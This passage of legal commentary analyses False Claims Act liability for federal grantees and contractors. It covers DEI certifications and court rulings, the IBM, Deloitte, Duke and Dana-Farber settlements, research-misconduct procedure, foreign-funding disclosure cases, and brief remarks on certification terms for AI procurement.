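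A second order, Executive Order 14398, followed on March 26, 2026. Published in the Federal Register as *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), it applies to contractors rather than grantees. Contractors must promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities", which the order defines as treating people differently by race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, contracting and access to programs. They must also open their records to the agency, report violations by subcontractors, and recognize that compliance is material to payment. Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Targets Federal Contractor DEI Discrimination* (2026) notes that subcontractors must also accept the clause, which extends it to many companies that never deal with the government directly.

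### Can the government make a condition material by saying so?

On August 25, 2026, the Ninth Circuit gave the fullest answer so far in *County of King v. Turner*. King County, Santa Clara County and other local governments had challenged new conditions on grants from HUD, the federal housing department, and the Department of Transportation. The conditions covered subjects that included immigration and "gender ideology", and they required recipients to acknowledge that their antidiscrimination certifications were material under the False Claims Act. A trial judge had blocked the conditions in June 2025.

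The majority upheld the block on the materiality acknowledgment. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* quotes Judge McKeown as explaining that the Act requires an objective inquiry into what tends to influence the government, "not what the government 'deem[s]' important". Courts must interpret "material" and apply it to the facts of each case. The government said the acknowledgment merely gave recipients notice. McKeown replied that a signed acknowledgment would leave the government with less to prove about materiality in court.

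Judge Bumatay, who dissented in part, saw no reason to block the acknowledgment. But he agreed that a recipient who signed it "could still contest materiality", because under *Escobar* an express condition of payment is relevant but not automatically decisive. So the judges differed mainly over whether the agencies could demand the acknowledgment.

The government has since also conceded that merely labeling a clause material does not make it so. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia made that argument in *Maryland v. Hegseth*, where they are challenging how agencies have carried out the 2026 order. In a brief of September 28, 2026, the government answered "True enough" and added that it would still have to prove materiality in any case under the Act. It maintained that its own statements about what it considers important are clearly relevant.

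That concession is slightly awkward for the government, which has little reason to demand an acknowledgment from every recipient unless it helps the government's case. If it does help, the government is using its grants to gain an advantage in future fraud suits and needs to show that Congress allowed this. McKeown better explains what the acknowledgment is for, because a jury that sees a university's signature under the words "is material" will probably need less persuading, whatever the judge tells it about *Escobar*. Bumatay's view is still reasonable, since people regularly sign documents that a lawyer may later use against them.

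The ruling interprets the powers of only two departments, and the block is preliminary. PublicCEO's *Santa Clara County and Broad Coalition Win Major Ninth Circuit Decision* (2026) reports that the court let the agencies require compliance with Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. It objected to DEI conditions that applied to a recipient's entire organization, including programs with no federal money. Mondaq's *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape The Trump Administration's DEI Executive Orders* reports that in June 2026 a trial judge in Seattle had blocked similar terms for another group of cities and counties because the agencies could not identify a statute that authorized them. Grantees outside these cases still have to sign the terms their agencies require.

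### Free speech and fair notice

Constitutional challenges have gone worse for grantees than challenges based on the limits of agency power. The Fourth Circuit decided the most important one on February 6, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Diaz. A professors' association, a group of university diversity officers and the city of Baltimore argued that the 2025 certification violated their freedom of speech. Diaz accepted that they had suffered an injury and could sue. Quoting another court, he said they faced a "lose-lose-lose choice" between changing their programs, giving up federal money, and signing the certification without changing their programs and risking a fraud case.

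The plaintiffs lost on the merits because they challenged the certification on its face, in all its applications. Read literally, it requires only compliance with existing discrimination law, and nobody has a free-speech right to break that law. The plaintiffs suspected that officials regarded all DEI programs as illegal. Diaz answered that this view was not in the text, and that a grantee could challenge an official's misreading of the law in a specific enforcement action. The certification's coverage of all a recipient's programs, not just the federally funded ones, gave him "some pause," but he did not think this was enough to block it. The plaintiffs dropped the case in June, citing the government's assurances in court that the certification adds nothing to existing law.

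The fair-notice argument is that a condition is unconstitutional if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument only for a separate order that told officials to end "equity-related" grants. Diaz reasoned that this order instructed officials, not grantees. He also relied on a Supreme Court decision that lets the government be vaguer when awarding money than when punishing people.

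Neither reason applies very well to the certification. Grantees have to sign it themselves, and a false one can cost them three times the government's loss, which is closer to a punishment than to losing a grant. A court could still uphold the certification by finding that the discrimination laws are clear enough, but the Fourth Circuit did not decide this question.

A federal judge in Chicago was more sympathetic to the free-speech argument. Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that helps women enter construction trades, won a preliminary order in 2025 against the Labor Department's use of the certification. The Northern District of Illinois' *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump* (2025) records that the judge originally extended this protection beyond the nonprofit, partly because of the speech rights at stake. The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal on January 30, 2026, and appears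 not to have ruled yet. According to National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026), the judges were most critical of the government, which had not explained in its briefs or at the hearing how lawful DEI differs from unlawful DEI.

The 2026 order for contractors defines its terms more carefully, which helped it survive. On October 14, federal judge Adam Abelson refused to block it, according to Wiessner (2026), *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*. He thought the phrase "racially discriminatory DEI activities" would have been a problem by itself, but the order defines those activities as "disparate treatment", an established legal term for intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'* reports that he also read the clause as covering only work under the contract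 that contains it. The government conceded that a contractor may study diseases that disproportionately affect one race and may discuss historical racial disparities.

The challengers dropped this case too, on October 28. They had lost their motion but obtained a narrow reading of the clause, which could help a contractor more than a temporary block. A contractor that runs a scholarship unconnected to its federal work, or publishes research on racial disparities, can now argue that it never broke the clause. If a court agrees, the certification was true and the court need not decide materiality.

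### The IBM and Deloitte settlements

The Justice Department announced the first settlement under the Initiative in April 2026. IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043, including civil penalties, according to *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*. The government alleged that IBM set race and sex goals for its business units and tied bonuses partly to meeting them. It also alleged that the company changed its interview criteria to produce "diverse interview slates" and limited some training and mentoring programs by race or sex. IBM received credit for disclosing facts early, helping to calculate the damages, and ending or changing the programs.

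IBM denied the alleged conduct and admitted no liability. Manatt's *DOJ Settles DEI Dispute With IBM For $17M* reports that $8,204,348 of the roughly $17 million payment was restitution. No court ruled on whether the alleged practices were illegal, whether IBM's certifications were false, or whether they were material. A company with large federal contracts may have good reasons to settle rather than litigate those questions.

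Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, settled for $21.5 million on August 25, the day of the Ninth Circuit's decision. The Justice Department's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026) describes alleged false certifications from 2017 to the present. Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Second DEI-Related False Claims Act Settlement* finds the allegations against Deloitte broadly similar to those against IBM, but more detailed. The government alleged that Deloitte set demographic goals for the employees it assigned to federal contracts. If true, this would connect the discrimination to the work the government was buying. The IBM agreement barely describes such a connection.

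In both cases the government also alleged a more traditional kind of fraud, that the company had charged the costs of its diversity practices to federal contracts. If a contractor bills an agency for something the contract doesn't allow, the agency overpays by a definite amount, and it is easy to see why this would matter. The settlements don't separate this theory from the false certifications, so they show little about what the certifications alone would be worth in court.

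The allegations go back to 2019 for IBM and 2017 for Deloitte, long before either of Trump's orders. The government relied on equal-opportunity terms that have been standard in federal contracts for decades, and it did not need the new certification to obtain a settlement.

Both companies were contractors, and no grantee appears to have settled a False Claims Act case under the Initiative yet. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reached a civil rights agreement in October 2026 that closed 18 federal investigations, but EconoTimes' *UNC Settles 18 Civil Rights Probes Without Settlement Payment* (2026) reports that the university paid nothing. It can keep competing for grants and contracts if it meets requirements on admissions, campus conduct and reporting through 2028.

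### Did the government care at the time?

The Justice Department argues that non-discrimination is a basic condition of federal funding. In its IBM announcement, Brenna Jenny said that a company that sorts employees by race or sex "is stepping outside the conditions under which the government agreed to contract". The argument has legal support. Title VI has applied to grantees since 1964 and allows agencies to cut off money to those that discriminate. It would be strange to say that a university had broken a trivial rule by knowingly excluding Black students from a federally funded program.

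Critics of the Initiative mostly worry about less obvious cases and the government's past conduct. Scott's *How Anti-DEI EO 14398 Impacts Government Contractors* notes that the government once encouraged and even required contractors to maintain equal-opportunity programs. Under a 1965 order, larger contractors had to write affirmative action plans, with placement goals for women and minorities where they were underrepresented. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, in the same document that created the new certification.

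This history could help a defendant on materiality. If officials read a company's demographic goals every year, approved of them and kept paying, that suggests under *Escobar* that the goals did not matter to the government's decision to pay. The history could also help on scienter, which now depends on what the defendant actually believed. A personnel director who modeled a program on federal guidance has good reason to say she thought it was legal.

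But this history is only a partial defense. The old rules required goals but forbade quotas and preferences in individual decisions. Officials who approved a company's goals may not have known that managers' bonuses depended on meeting them, or that some training courses were closed to white men. The government could reasonably argue that it knew only about the lawful part of the program. The defense is therefore stronger for practices the company openly reported than for those it kept quiet about, such as the "non-public" workforce goals that the government says Deloitte used.

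The date of the payment also matters. A contracting officer who paid an invoice in 2021 worked for an administration that promoted diversity programs, so a 2025 order is poor evidence of what would have influenced her. A grantee that draws down money in 2026 can hardly claim that the government is indifferent. The Initiative's theory should therefore be stronger for newer payments, provided that agencies actually withhold money from recipients they know are discriminating.

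Title VI requires an agency to seek voluntary compliance and offer a hearing before it cuts off funds, so agencies have usually negotiated instead. A defense lawyer could cite the North Carolina agreement as evidence that the government kept funding the university after investigating it for discrimination. The government would respond that it had only allegations, and that it obtained changes in return for closing the investigations. Both arguments are plausible, and a declaration of materiality in the award wouldn't settle which one a jury should accept.

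### Buying AI on the same terms

The government has begun to use similar language when it buys AI. A July 2025 order by Trump required agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles it called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased AI" from the Office of Management and Budget reportedly describes compliance as material to payment. The General Services Administration, which negotiates many purchases for the whole government, circulated draft AI clauses in March and June 2026, but these create no liability until an agency puts them in a contract and a vendor signs it.

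If a contract calls neutrality material, a court should treat that label like the one in the antidiscrimination certification, as relevant evidence that the vendor can contest. The vendor would have unusually good evidence of its own, because an agency's staff use a language model every day and read what it writes, whereas they can't see whether a university has encrypted its servers. If they notice slanted answers and renew the subscription without complaining, the vendor will have the kind of evidence that defeated Harman.

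The government would have a better case when a certification concerns something its staff can't see. Suppose a vendor certifies that it has not instructed its model to favor one political party, and an engineer later reveals that it had. The vendor made a specific statement about a present fact, it knew the statement was false, and the agency paid without knowing. The plaintiff would still have to show that the agency cared. The agency could make that much easier to show by testing models before it buys them and rejecting those that fail.

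## What has happened to grantees who falsified research?

A funding agency wants the research it pays for to be true, so a grantee that invented data will usually struggle to argue that the lie didn't matter. Several universities and hospitals have paid millions of dollars to settle such cases under the False Claims Act. But the government usually deals with dishonest scientists through a separate federal procedure, in which the scientist's own institution investigates first and the penalties fall mostly on the scientist.

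### How an institution investigates its own scientists

Suppose a researcher at our university notices that two photographs in her supervisor's grant application are identical, although their captions describe different mice. If the application went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the university must follow part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees these cases for NIH and the department's other public health agencies. The National Science Foundation has its own rules.

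HHS revised part 93 in 2024. The new text, which ORI (2025) posted online, applies to allegations that an institution receives on or after January 1, 2026. The 2005 rule still covers older allegations unless the institution and the accused scientist both choose the new one in writing. Institutions had until April 30, 2026 to submit their revised policies, according to *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026), a guide from ACRP, an association of clinical researchers.

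The rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Fabrication means making up results. Falsification includes manipulating materials or equipment, and changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. Reusing one photograph for two mice would be misconduct if the supervisor did it on purpose, but not if he inserted the wrong file by mistake.

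The university first checks whether the allegation is credible, specific and covered by the rule. If so, it must secure the laboratory's records, if possible before or when it tells the supervisor about the complaint. It then has 90 days for an inquiry, a preliminary review that can't end in a finding of misconduct. If the allegation may have substance, the university begins a full investigation within 30 days. The investigators interview the supervisor, the accuser and other witnesses, transcribe every interview, and pursue any significant leads, including signs of further misconduct. They have 180 days to finish unless ORI grants an extension. The supervisor can comment on the draft report before a senior official makes the university's decision.

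HHS estimated that the paperwork would take institutions about 221,000 hours a year and cost them $24.5 million, or roughly $106,000 for each of the 230 institutions it expected to be affected.

To find misconduct, the university must show that the supervisor departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness here means indifference to a known risk that the data were fabricated, falsified or plagiarized. The university can use a lack of records as evidence against him if he deliberately destroyed them after learning of the allegations, or if he claims to have them but refuses to produce them. A scientist who says the originals were lost years ago is in a better position, unless someone can disprove this.

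The university sends the whole record to ORI, which can close the case, settle it or make its own finding. A scientist who disputes ORI's finding has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The judge considers only whether ORI acted reasonably on the existing record, and neither side can demand new documents or testimony. HHS can then reprimand the scientist, require supervision, terminate a grant, or demand that a paper be corrected or retracted. It may also try to recover the money spent on the affected work. Debarment follows a separate procedure.

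The rule generally covers only misconduct within six years before the allegation. But if the scientist cites or reuses the falsified data within those six years for his own potential benefit, the older misconduct also counts. Scientists build new grant applications on their earlier papers, so this exception could let ORI pursue old misconduct throughout a scientist's career.

### How a fraud case differs

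ORI and a plaintiff under the False Claims Act face the same standard of proof: they must show that their account is more likely true than not. The plaintiff has more to prove, though, because a fabricated experiment doesn't violate the Act until somebody uses it to get federal money, and the falsehood must also be material to the payment. The plaintiff may have to convince a jury, while ORI relies largely on the university's own investigation.

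ORI makes misconduct findings about individuals, and acts against an institution mainly when the institution has mishandled an allegation. Plaintiffs under the Act usually sue the institution instead, because it received the grant and can afford to pay, but they can also sue the scientist. Retraction Watch's *False claims allegations cost Mass General, former Harvard researcher* (2021) reported that a hospital and a scientist had together paid more than $1 million.

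Part 93 lets HHS seek repayment, while the False Claims Act allows triple damages plus penalties. A university can therefore discipline its scientist, cooperate with ORI and still face liability for much more than repayment. If ORI believes civil or criminal fraud may have occurred, it must promptly refer the matter to the Justice Department or another investigative body.

Part 93 also requires an official to assure HHS every year that the institution has a misconduct policy, follows it and complies with the rest of the rule. HHS's health agencies can release research money only to institutions with an active assurance. If a university suppresses an allegation and then renews its assurance, a plaintiff could call the assurance a false certification, even if the university never knew whether the data were genuine.

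### Duke University

Joseph Thomas used that theory against Duke, a private university, although his main claim was simpler. He was a research analyst in Duke's pulmonary division, where a technician, Erin Potts-Kant, produced mouse data for the Airway Physiology Laboratory. Duke fired her in 2013 for embezzling grant funds. Duke has since admitted that she completely falsified data in some cases, according to Bricker Graydon's *Duke University to pay $112 million in research fraud settlement*. She pleaded guilty to embezzling more than $25,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case*.

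Thomas filed a qui tam suit against Duke, its health system, Potts-Kant and William Foster, who ran the laboratory. He appears to have filed in 2013, based on the docket number on the *Amended Complaint*, though Bricker Graydon gives the year as 2014. He claimed that the fabricated data were linked to as much as $200 million in federal grants, according to Pulse Uganda's *Duke to pay $112.5 million over claim it falsified data*. Tripling that figure gives the $600 million that Times Higher Education mentions as Duke's possible exposure.

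Duke asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Thomas hadn't plausibly shown that grant applications and progress reports contained false data. His lawyers responded in a *Brief in Opposition to MTD* that they almost certainly did, because Duke needed such results to win the grants, used the grants to produce them, and had to report them to the agencies. Two further counts alleged that Duke had falsely certified its research integrity assurance.

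The Justice Department declined to take over the case, so Thomas pursued it on the government's behalf. Duke settled in March 2019 for $112.5 million, about six years after it says it discovered possible misconduct. According to the Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million*, the settlement covered 30 grants from NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency. The government contended that the false data led both agencies to pay money they otherwise would not have paid. Thomas received $33.75 million, or 30 percent of the settlement. No court decided whether Duke was liable.

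One technician could cause this much damage because other people relied on her measurements. A false result in one experiment can support a paper, the paper can support a grant application, and progress reports under the new grant can cite both. Thomas's suit alleged fraud from 2006 to 2013, but the settlement covers claims up to 2018, five years after Duke fired her. The government didn't explain the longer period in its announcement. The most likely reason is that Duke researchers kept drawing money on grants that depended on the earlier data.

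This also bears on what Duke knew. A university that trusts a dishonest technician may not know that its applications are false. Once it learns that her data are unreliable, it has to find out which grants used them, and its later payment requests are harder to call innocent. Thomas's lawyers also argued that the health system was liable for what Potts-Kant and Foster did to the extent that they acted as its employees or agents.

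### Dana-Farber Cancer Institute

Sholto David, a molecular biologist in Wales who looks for errors in published papers, never worked at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. He found the institute's papers by following chains of coauthors, and in January 2024 he wrote a blog post about suspicious images in dozens of them. Three months later he filed a qui tam suit that cited 95 studies and listed several grants that had relied on data in some of those studies, according to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025). His lawyer, Eugenie Reich, said most of the evidence was already public.

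The institute settled for $15 million in December 2025, only 20 months after David sued. Eva Gunasekera, a whistleblower lawyer who used to work at the Justice Department, told Retraction Watch that such cases usually take at least three years. WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025) explains that the department took over David's suit solely to settle it. David received $2,625,000, or 17.5 percent of the settlement, a smaller share than Thomas's, partly because the Act sets a lower range when the government takes over a suit.

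The settlement covers ten grants in two groups. Dana-Farber admitted that its researchers used money from six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers containing misrepresented or duplicated images and data. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, researchers used the same image to represent different experimental conditions, mice or points in time, and rotated, magnified or stretched other images. Dana-Farber also admitted that a supervising researcher hadn't overseen the researchers sufficiently, and that it had spent grant money on costs the six grants didn't allow.

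A second researcher won the other four NIH grants. The applications discussed a 2015 *Nature Medicine* article that the researcher had co-authored, but did not disclose that some of its images and data were misrepresented or duplicated. The journal corrected the article twice in 2024, far too late for NIH to take the errors into account.

For the six grants, the government argued that Dana-Farber had falsely certified compliance with the award terms and charged NIH for work that NIH shouldn't have paid for. For the other four, it argued fraudulent inducement, meaning that the institute had obtained the grants through misleading statements. Fraudulent inducement could cost a grantee more because it can cover every later payment under the grant.

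KFF Health News' *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Will Pay $15M To Settle Case Over Flawed Data* notes, citing Stat, that the institute's admissions did not include intentional fraud. Reich herself described the first group as a pattern of "flawed data" under a scientist who should have paid more attention, not as misconduct. That would have been a problem for the government at trial, because poor supervision sounds like mere negligence. The government would have needed evidence that somebody knew the images were wrong or recklessly disregarded the risk that they were.

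Public criticism might have supplied some of that evidence, although a posted comment doesn't prove that the researcher read it. David pointed to many comments on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, about suspicious images in work by one of Dana-Farber's leaders. A laboratory head who knows that readers have questioned three of his papers, and cites them in an application without checking them, looks much more reckless than one whom nobody has warned.

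More cases like this are probably coming. Jenny told Congress in June 2026 that the Justice Department's Civil Division had multiple active investigations into falsified or manipulated images in grant applications. An outsider can find duplicated images without access to a laboratory, and a settlement worth over $2.6 million gives other image checkers a reason to try.

### Smaller settlements and self-disclosure

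Most falsification cases cost far less than Duke's. Retraction Watch puts typical settlements at around $10 million, with some much smaller. The University of Washington paid $801,756 over a professor's falsified documentation for a single grant, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and University of Washington resolve claims researcher falsified grant application* (2021). Athira, a drug developer that had recently cut 70 percent of its workforce, agreed to pay $4 million, according to Retraction Watch's *Biotech company agrees to pay $4 million to settle data falsification allegations* (2025).

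Northwestern University reported itself to the HHS inspector general and agreed in November 2025 to pay $2,303,749, according to HHS-OIG's *Northwestern University Agreed to Pay $2.3 Million* (2025). The inspector general alleged that a former researcher had falsified work under one NIH award, and that this researcher and others had then cited it in applications, reports and other submissions for two more. False results were also used beyond the original grant in the Duke case.

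Northwestern's settlement resolved allegations under the Civil Monetary Penalties Law, not the False Claims Act. That law lets the HHS inspector general seek penalties for false claims and false statements involving the department's money. The inspector general can pursue these cases administratively, without a whistleblower or a lawsuit in federal court. Institutions also use this route to resolve more ordinary problems. According to HHS-OIG's *University of Missouri* (2026), the university's Columbia campus settled for $121,600.50 in July 2026 after disclosing that staff had charged NIH for services not performed, time not spent, and other improper costs.

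Purdue University paid even less than Northwestern, though it didn't report itself. HHS sent the university evidence that cast doubt on the work of Alice Chang, a cancer researcher. Purdue then investigated and cooperated. In November 2023 it settled under the False Claims Act for $737,391, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement With Purdue University For False Claims in Research Grant Applications* (2023). The department said Chang had falsified data in two papers and 17 grant applications to NIH and the Army.

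Purdue's payment looks surprisingly small given the scale of the falsification. ORI found that Chang had reused data to represent unrelated experiments in 384 figure panels across 16 NIH applications, but it lists only two of those applications as funded. The government doesn't lose grant money on an application it rejects, although the Act's penalties can still apply. Duke's settlement covered 30 grants, which probably explains more of the difference between the two payments than Purdue's good behavior does.

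In the misconduct process, Chang agreed to a ten-year exclusion from federal grants and contracts, beginning in December 2022, and to request corrections to both papers. She neither admitted nor denied ORI's findings about the papers. Her university paid the money eleven months later, about five years after it first received notice of the problem, according to Feldesman's *The Intersection of Research Misconduct and the False Claims Act* (2024).

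False statements in rejected applications can still cost a scientist money. Timothy Niewold, a physician and researcher in New York, agreed to pay $160,000 under the Civil Monetary Penalties Law over four NIH applications, three of which NIH hadn't funded. HHS-OIG's *Dr. Timothy Niewold Agreed to Pay $160,000* (2024) describes an allegation about his research resources rather than his results. In the three unfunded applications, he allegedly claimed that a research center would give him more than 1,600 blood samples and that they were immediately available.

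Lawyers who advise grantees usually recommend disclosure and cooperation. Feldesman argues that Purdue could have owed much more without it. WilmerHale makes a similar argument about Dana-Farber, which reported additional allegations of misconduct and handed over documents without a subpoena. More than $8.5 million of its $15 million settlement was restitution, so the government settled for less than double its claimed loss. This is decent evidence that cooperation reduces the multiple of its losses that the government collects, but it doesn't show that a university should expect to save money by reporting a problem that nobody else would have found.

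A university may have little choice anyway. Federal grant rules require it to disclose credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation connected to an award, and after David's success, it can't safely assume that a duplicated image in a ten-year-old paper will go unnoticed.

### Two whistleblowers who lost

Pamela Berge, a Cornell doctoral student who had done research at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, alleged that the university and its researchers had failed to credit or accurately report her work in applications to NIH. She won at trial, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in January 1997, according to Sherman's *The False Claims Act*, a column on public health law.

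The Fourth Circuit applied essentially today's materiality test to the decision to fund the grant, as shown in its 1997 opinion, reproduced on LSU's website as *False Claims Arising from Medical Research*. Berge had worked on one small part of a large, well-established program, and the judges thought it was hubris for a graduate student to believe that such grants depended on her results.

The wording was unkind, but the reasoning is sound. If NIH would have funded the program with or without her work, leaving out her name didn't obtain any money. A supervisor who steals a student's ideas may badly wrong her without defrauding the government. Similarly, the revised part 93 treats plagiarism as misconduct but excludes disputes over authorship or credit, including those between former collaborators.

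Kenneth Jones would have had an easier time arguing materiality. He sued Brigham and Women's Hospital, Massachusetts General Hospital and two scientists over a grant of more than $12 million for research on aging. As National Law Review's *First Circuit Rejects Relator's Attempt to Revive FCA Case* (2015) explains, one of the scientists, Ronald Killiany, had measured a small brain structure called the entorhinal cortex to see whether its size could predict who would later develop Alzheimer's disease. Killiany later remeasured some of the brain scans, and the new figures gave the study a stronger result. Jones, a statistician on the project, alleged that Killiany had changed the measurements to get that result, while the defendants said he had corrected them.

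The trial judge ruled for the defendants without a trial, but the First Circuit revived the suit in 2012. Justia's *Jones v. Brigham & Women's Hospital* (2012) reports that the judge had wrongly excluded or ignored some of the expert testimony. The appeals court distinguished between choosing one defensible way to measure a brain and exaggerating measurements to prove a hypothesis. A jury would have to decide which Killiany had done.

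The jury found for the defendants, answering no to both key questions on the verdict form, according to Midpage, a legal research service. The First Circuit upheld the verdict in 2015, finding sufficient evidence for it, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Brigham & Women's Hosp* (2015). Jones recovered nothing, but the 2012 decision is still useful to whistleblowers who want to get a scientific fraud case to trial.

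### Why scientific disagreement is hard to prove as fraud

A scientist might measure a brain structure on forty scans and find no effect, then look again, decide that she drew the boundary in the wrong place on ten of them, and correct those ten. With the corrections, the measurements might show an effect. An honest scientist and a dishonest one could leave the same two sets of numbers in the file.

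Experts can testify on either side about whether the second set is less accurate, and if both opinions are respectable, the plaintiff will struggle to show that the application was false at all. Even if the second set is clearly wrong, the scientist may have believed it was accurate, and under *SuperValu* her actual belief matters. If a later team fails to reproduce her result, that shows at most that she was mistaken.

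The plaintiff therefore needs evidence about how she worked, including whether she knew which patients had become ill when she remeasured their scans, and whether she rechecked only the scans that weakened her hypothesis. If the application states that she took the measurements without knowing the patients' diagnoses, but her emails show that she had a list of them at the time, the plaintiff can show a false statement of fact without relying on anyone's view of brain anatomy.

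Duplicated images are also easier to prove, because a jury can see that one photograph can't show two different mice without understanding cancer biology. David could establish the duplication from published papers, whereas Jones needed inside knowledge and expert witnesses and still lost. But a duplicate proves only that the figure is wrong. The plaintiff still has to show who put it there, and whether the person who cited the figure in a grant application knew it was wrong.

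The government would face the same problem with conditions on computing time for AI developers. If a developer certifies that it tested a model "adequately" for dangerous abilities, its lawyers can probably find a respected engineer who agrees. But an employee with access to the logs could disprove a false certification that the developer ran a specified test on the final version of the model and reported every result.

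## What has happened to grantees who hid foreign funding or neglected security?

A laboratory can do sound research and still break the terms of its award, for example by hiding that a Chinese university also employs its director or by keeping sensitive military data on computers without antivirus software. Several universities and a large hospital have settled False Claims Act cases over rules like these, which concern who funds the work and how the laboratory does it. No court found any of them liable. Conditions on computing time for AI developers would mostly be similar rules, so these cases are the closest precedents for enforcing those conditions.

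### What grantees must disclose

A university that applies for a federal research grant usually has to list the "current and pending support" of its lead researchers. According to the Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations*, this covers all resources available to them for their research, from any source, including foreign governments. A professor can generally accept foreign money, such as a grant from a German company, as long as the application lists it.

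Suppose a professor has promised eight months of every year to a laboratory in Shanghai and now promises another six to NSF. She can't keep both promises, but NSF won't know that unless the university discloses the Shanghai work. According to the Department of Justice's *Cleveland Clinic to Pay Over $7 Million to Settle Allegations*, NIH also uses these disclosures to check for duplicate funding and for financial interests that could affect a researcher's objectivity.

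Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965 separately requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts to the Department of Education once these reach $250,000 from one source in a calendar year. A university could report a large contract with the Chinese technology company Huawei to the Education Department and still leave it out of a professor's application to NSF. Investigators have learned to compare Section 117 reports with grant applications.

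NASA's rule goes beyond disclosure. Since 2011, federal law has barred the agency from spending money on collaboration with China or Chinese-owned companies, and Jenny told Congress that recipients must certify they will not take part in any. The University of Delaware paid $715,580 over a NASA grant issued in June 2020. According to the Department of Justice's *University of Delaware Failed to Disclose Professor’s Foreign Government Ties*, the university had not disclosed that one of the lead researchers worked for a Chinese university, belonged to a Chinese talent recruitment program and held a Chinese government grant. The government alleged that this omission caused NASA to break the law. That is a strong argument that the omission was material, because a fact that makes an agency's spending illegal is almost certain to matter to the agency.

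### Stanford, Maryland and the Cleveland Clinic

The Stanford case began with a 2020 Education Department report on Section 117. Morgan Lewis' *False Claims Act Enforcement Continues to Target Education Industry* (2023) infers from the settlement that no whistleblower was involved. The Justice Department subpoenaed Stanford's records of foreign gifts, funding and research support from 2015 to 2020, and the funding agencies checked them against their own awards. Stanford persuaded the Justice Department that many of its proposals complied with the rules. That left 23 awards to 12 professors, according to The Stanford Daily's *DOJ investigator unveils Stanford’s $1.9 million settlement deal* (2024).

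Eleven of the professors had undisclosed foreign support on 16 proposals. The twelfth worked under contract for Fudan University in Shanghai and had a grant from China's national science foundation. Thomas Corcoran, the government lawyer who co-led the investigation, told Defino (2023, *DOJ*) that the contract required the professor to spend significant periods at Fudan, that undisclosed foreign work had left him overcommitted, and that the agencies were shocked to learn of it. The group's undisclosed support came from seven countries, including China, Germany, Japan and Australia.

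Stanford agreed in the fall of 2023 to pay $1,938,682. About $1.33 million of this was restitution for the professors' salaries, benefits and overhead charged to the awards, and the rest was a negotiated penalty.

Stanford had asked the government to resolve the matter administratively rather than under the False Claims Act. It also said it had not known it had to disclose gifts from industry. Corcoran didn't accept this, because some of the gifts came with detailed research plans that would take up a professor's time. But one professor showed the student newspaper a message in which a manager at a Stanford research office suggested that such gifts didn't need to be disclosed. That message would have helped Stanford at trial, where its liability would have depended partly on what it believed. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, said he would have preferred the university to contest the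 case if nobody had done anything wrong.

The University of Maryland paid $500,000 in 2024 over five proposals to NSF and the Army between 2015 and 2020. According to the Department of Justice's *University of Maryland, College Park Agrees to Pay $500,000*, the proposals left out three researchers' funding from a Huawei gift for battery research and from grants by Taobao, part of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, for projects on crowd behavior and custom-made clothing. NSF's inspector general started the investigation by checking whether gifts and contracts covered by Section 117 also appeared in grant proposals. The university told its student newspaper, The Diamondback (2024), that the omissions came from "good faith interpretations" of the guidance or from clerical errors. If that was true, Maryland didn't violate the Act, but because it agreed to pay, nobody had to prove otherwise.

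The Cleveland Clinic paid far more, $7.6 million, over one researcher. Half of the money was restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the clinic, signed in May 2024. The government alleged that between November 2013 and May 2020 the clinic left the researcher's foreign support out of applications, updates and progress reports for three NIH grants, and falsely certified that these submissions were accurate. Clinic employees also shared passwords, and some filed false submissions under the researcher's name.

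Federal agents had arrested the researcher, geneticist Qing Wang, in May 2020, and the clinic fired him the same day. Prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2021. His former lawyer, Peter Zeidenberg, told Report on Research Compliance (2024) that Wang had made all the required disclosures and that clinic staff had filled in the forms without checking with him. He also said the applications listed a dozen papers that named Wang's Chinese grants. The clinic said it was surprised that the government pursued it, because it had cooperated for years and prosecutors had assured it that it was not the target.

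Zeidenberg's account may clear Wang, but it doesn't help the clinic much. An institution that certifies a list of grants without asking the scientist who holds them is at least arguably reckless. The papers are also weak evidence against materiality, because *Escobar* gives weight to what NIH actually knew, not to what a diligent reviewer could have pieced together from footnotes.

The clinic's restitution was nearly three times Stanford's, although Stanford's case covered 23 awards and the clinic's only three. The most likely explanation is that the government valued the losses differently. NIH contended that it would not have made the three awards if it had known about the Chinese support, whereas Stanford repaid only the costs associated with particular professors.

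NIH also placed special conditions on all of the clinic's grants for a year, starting in October 2024. A senior employee had to attest personally that the information about other support was true and complete, so the government would know whom to question if it proved false.

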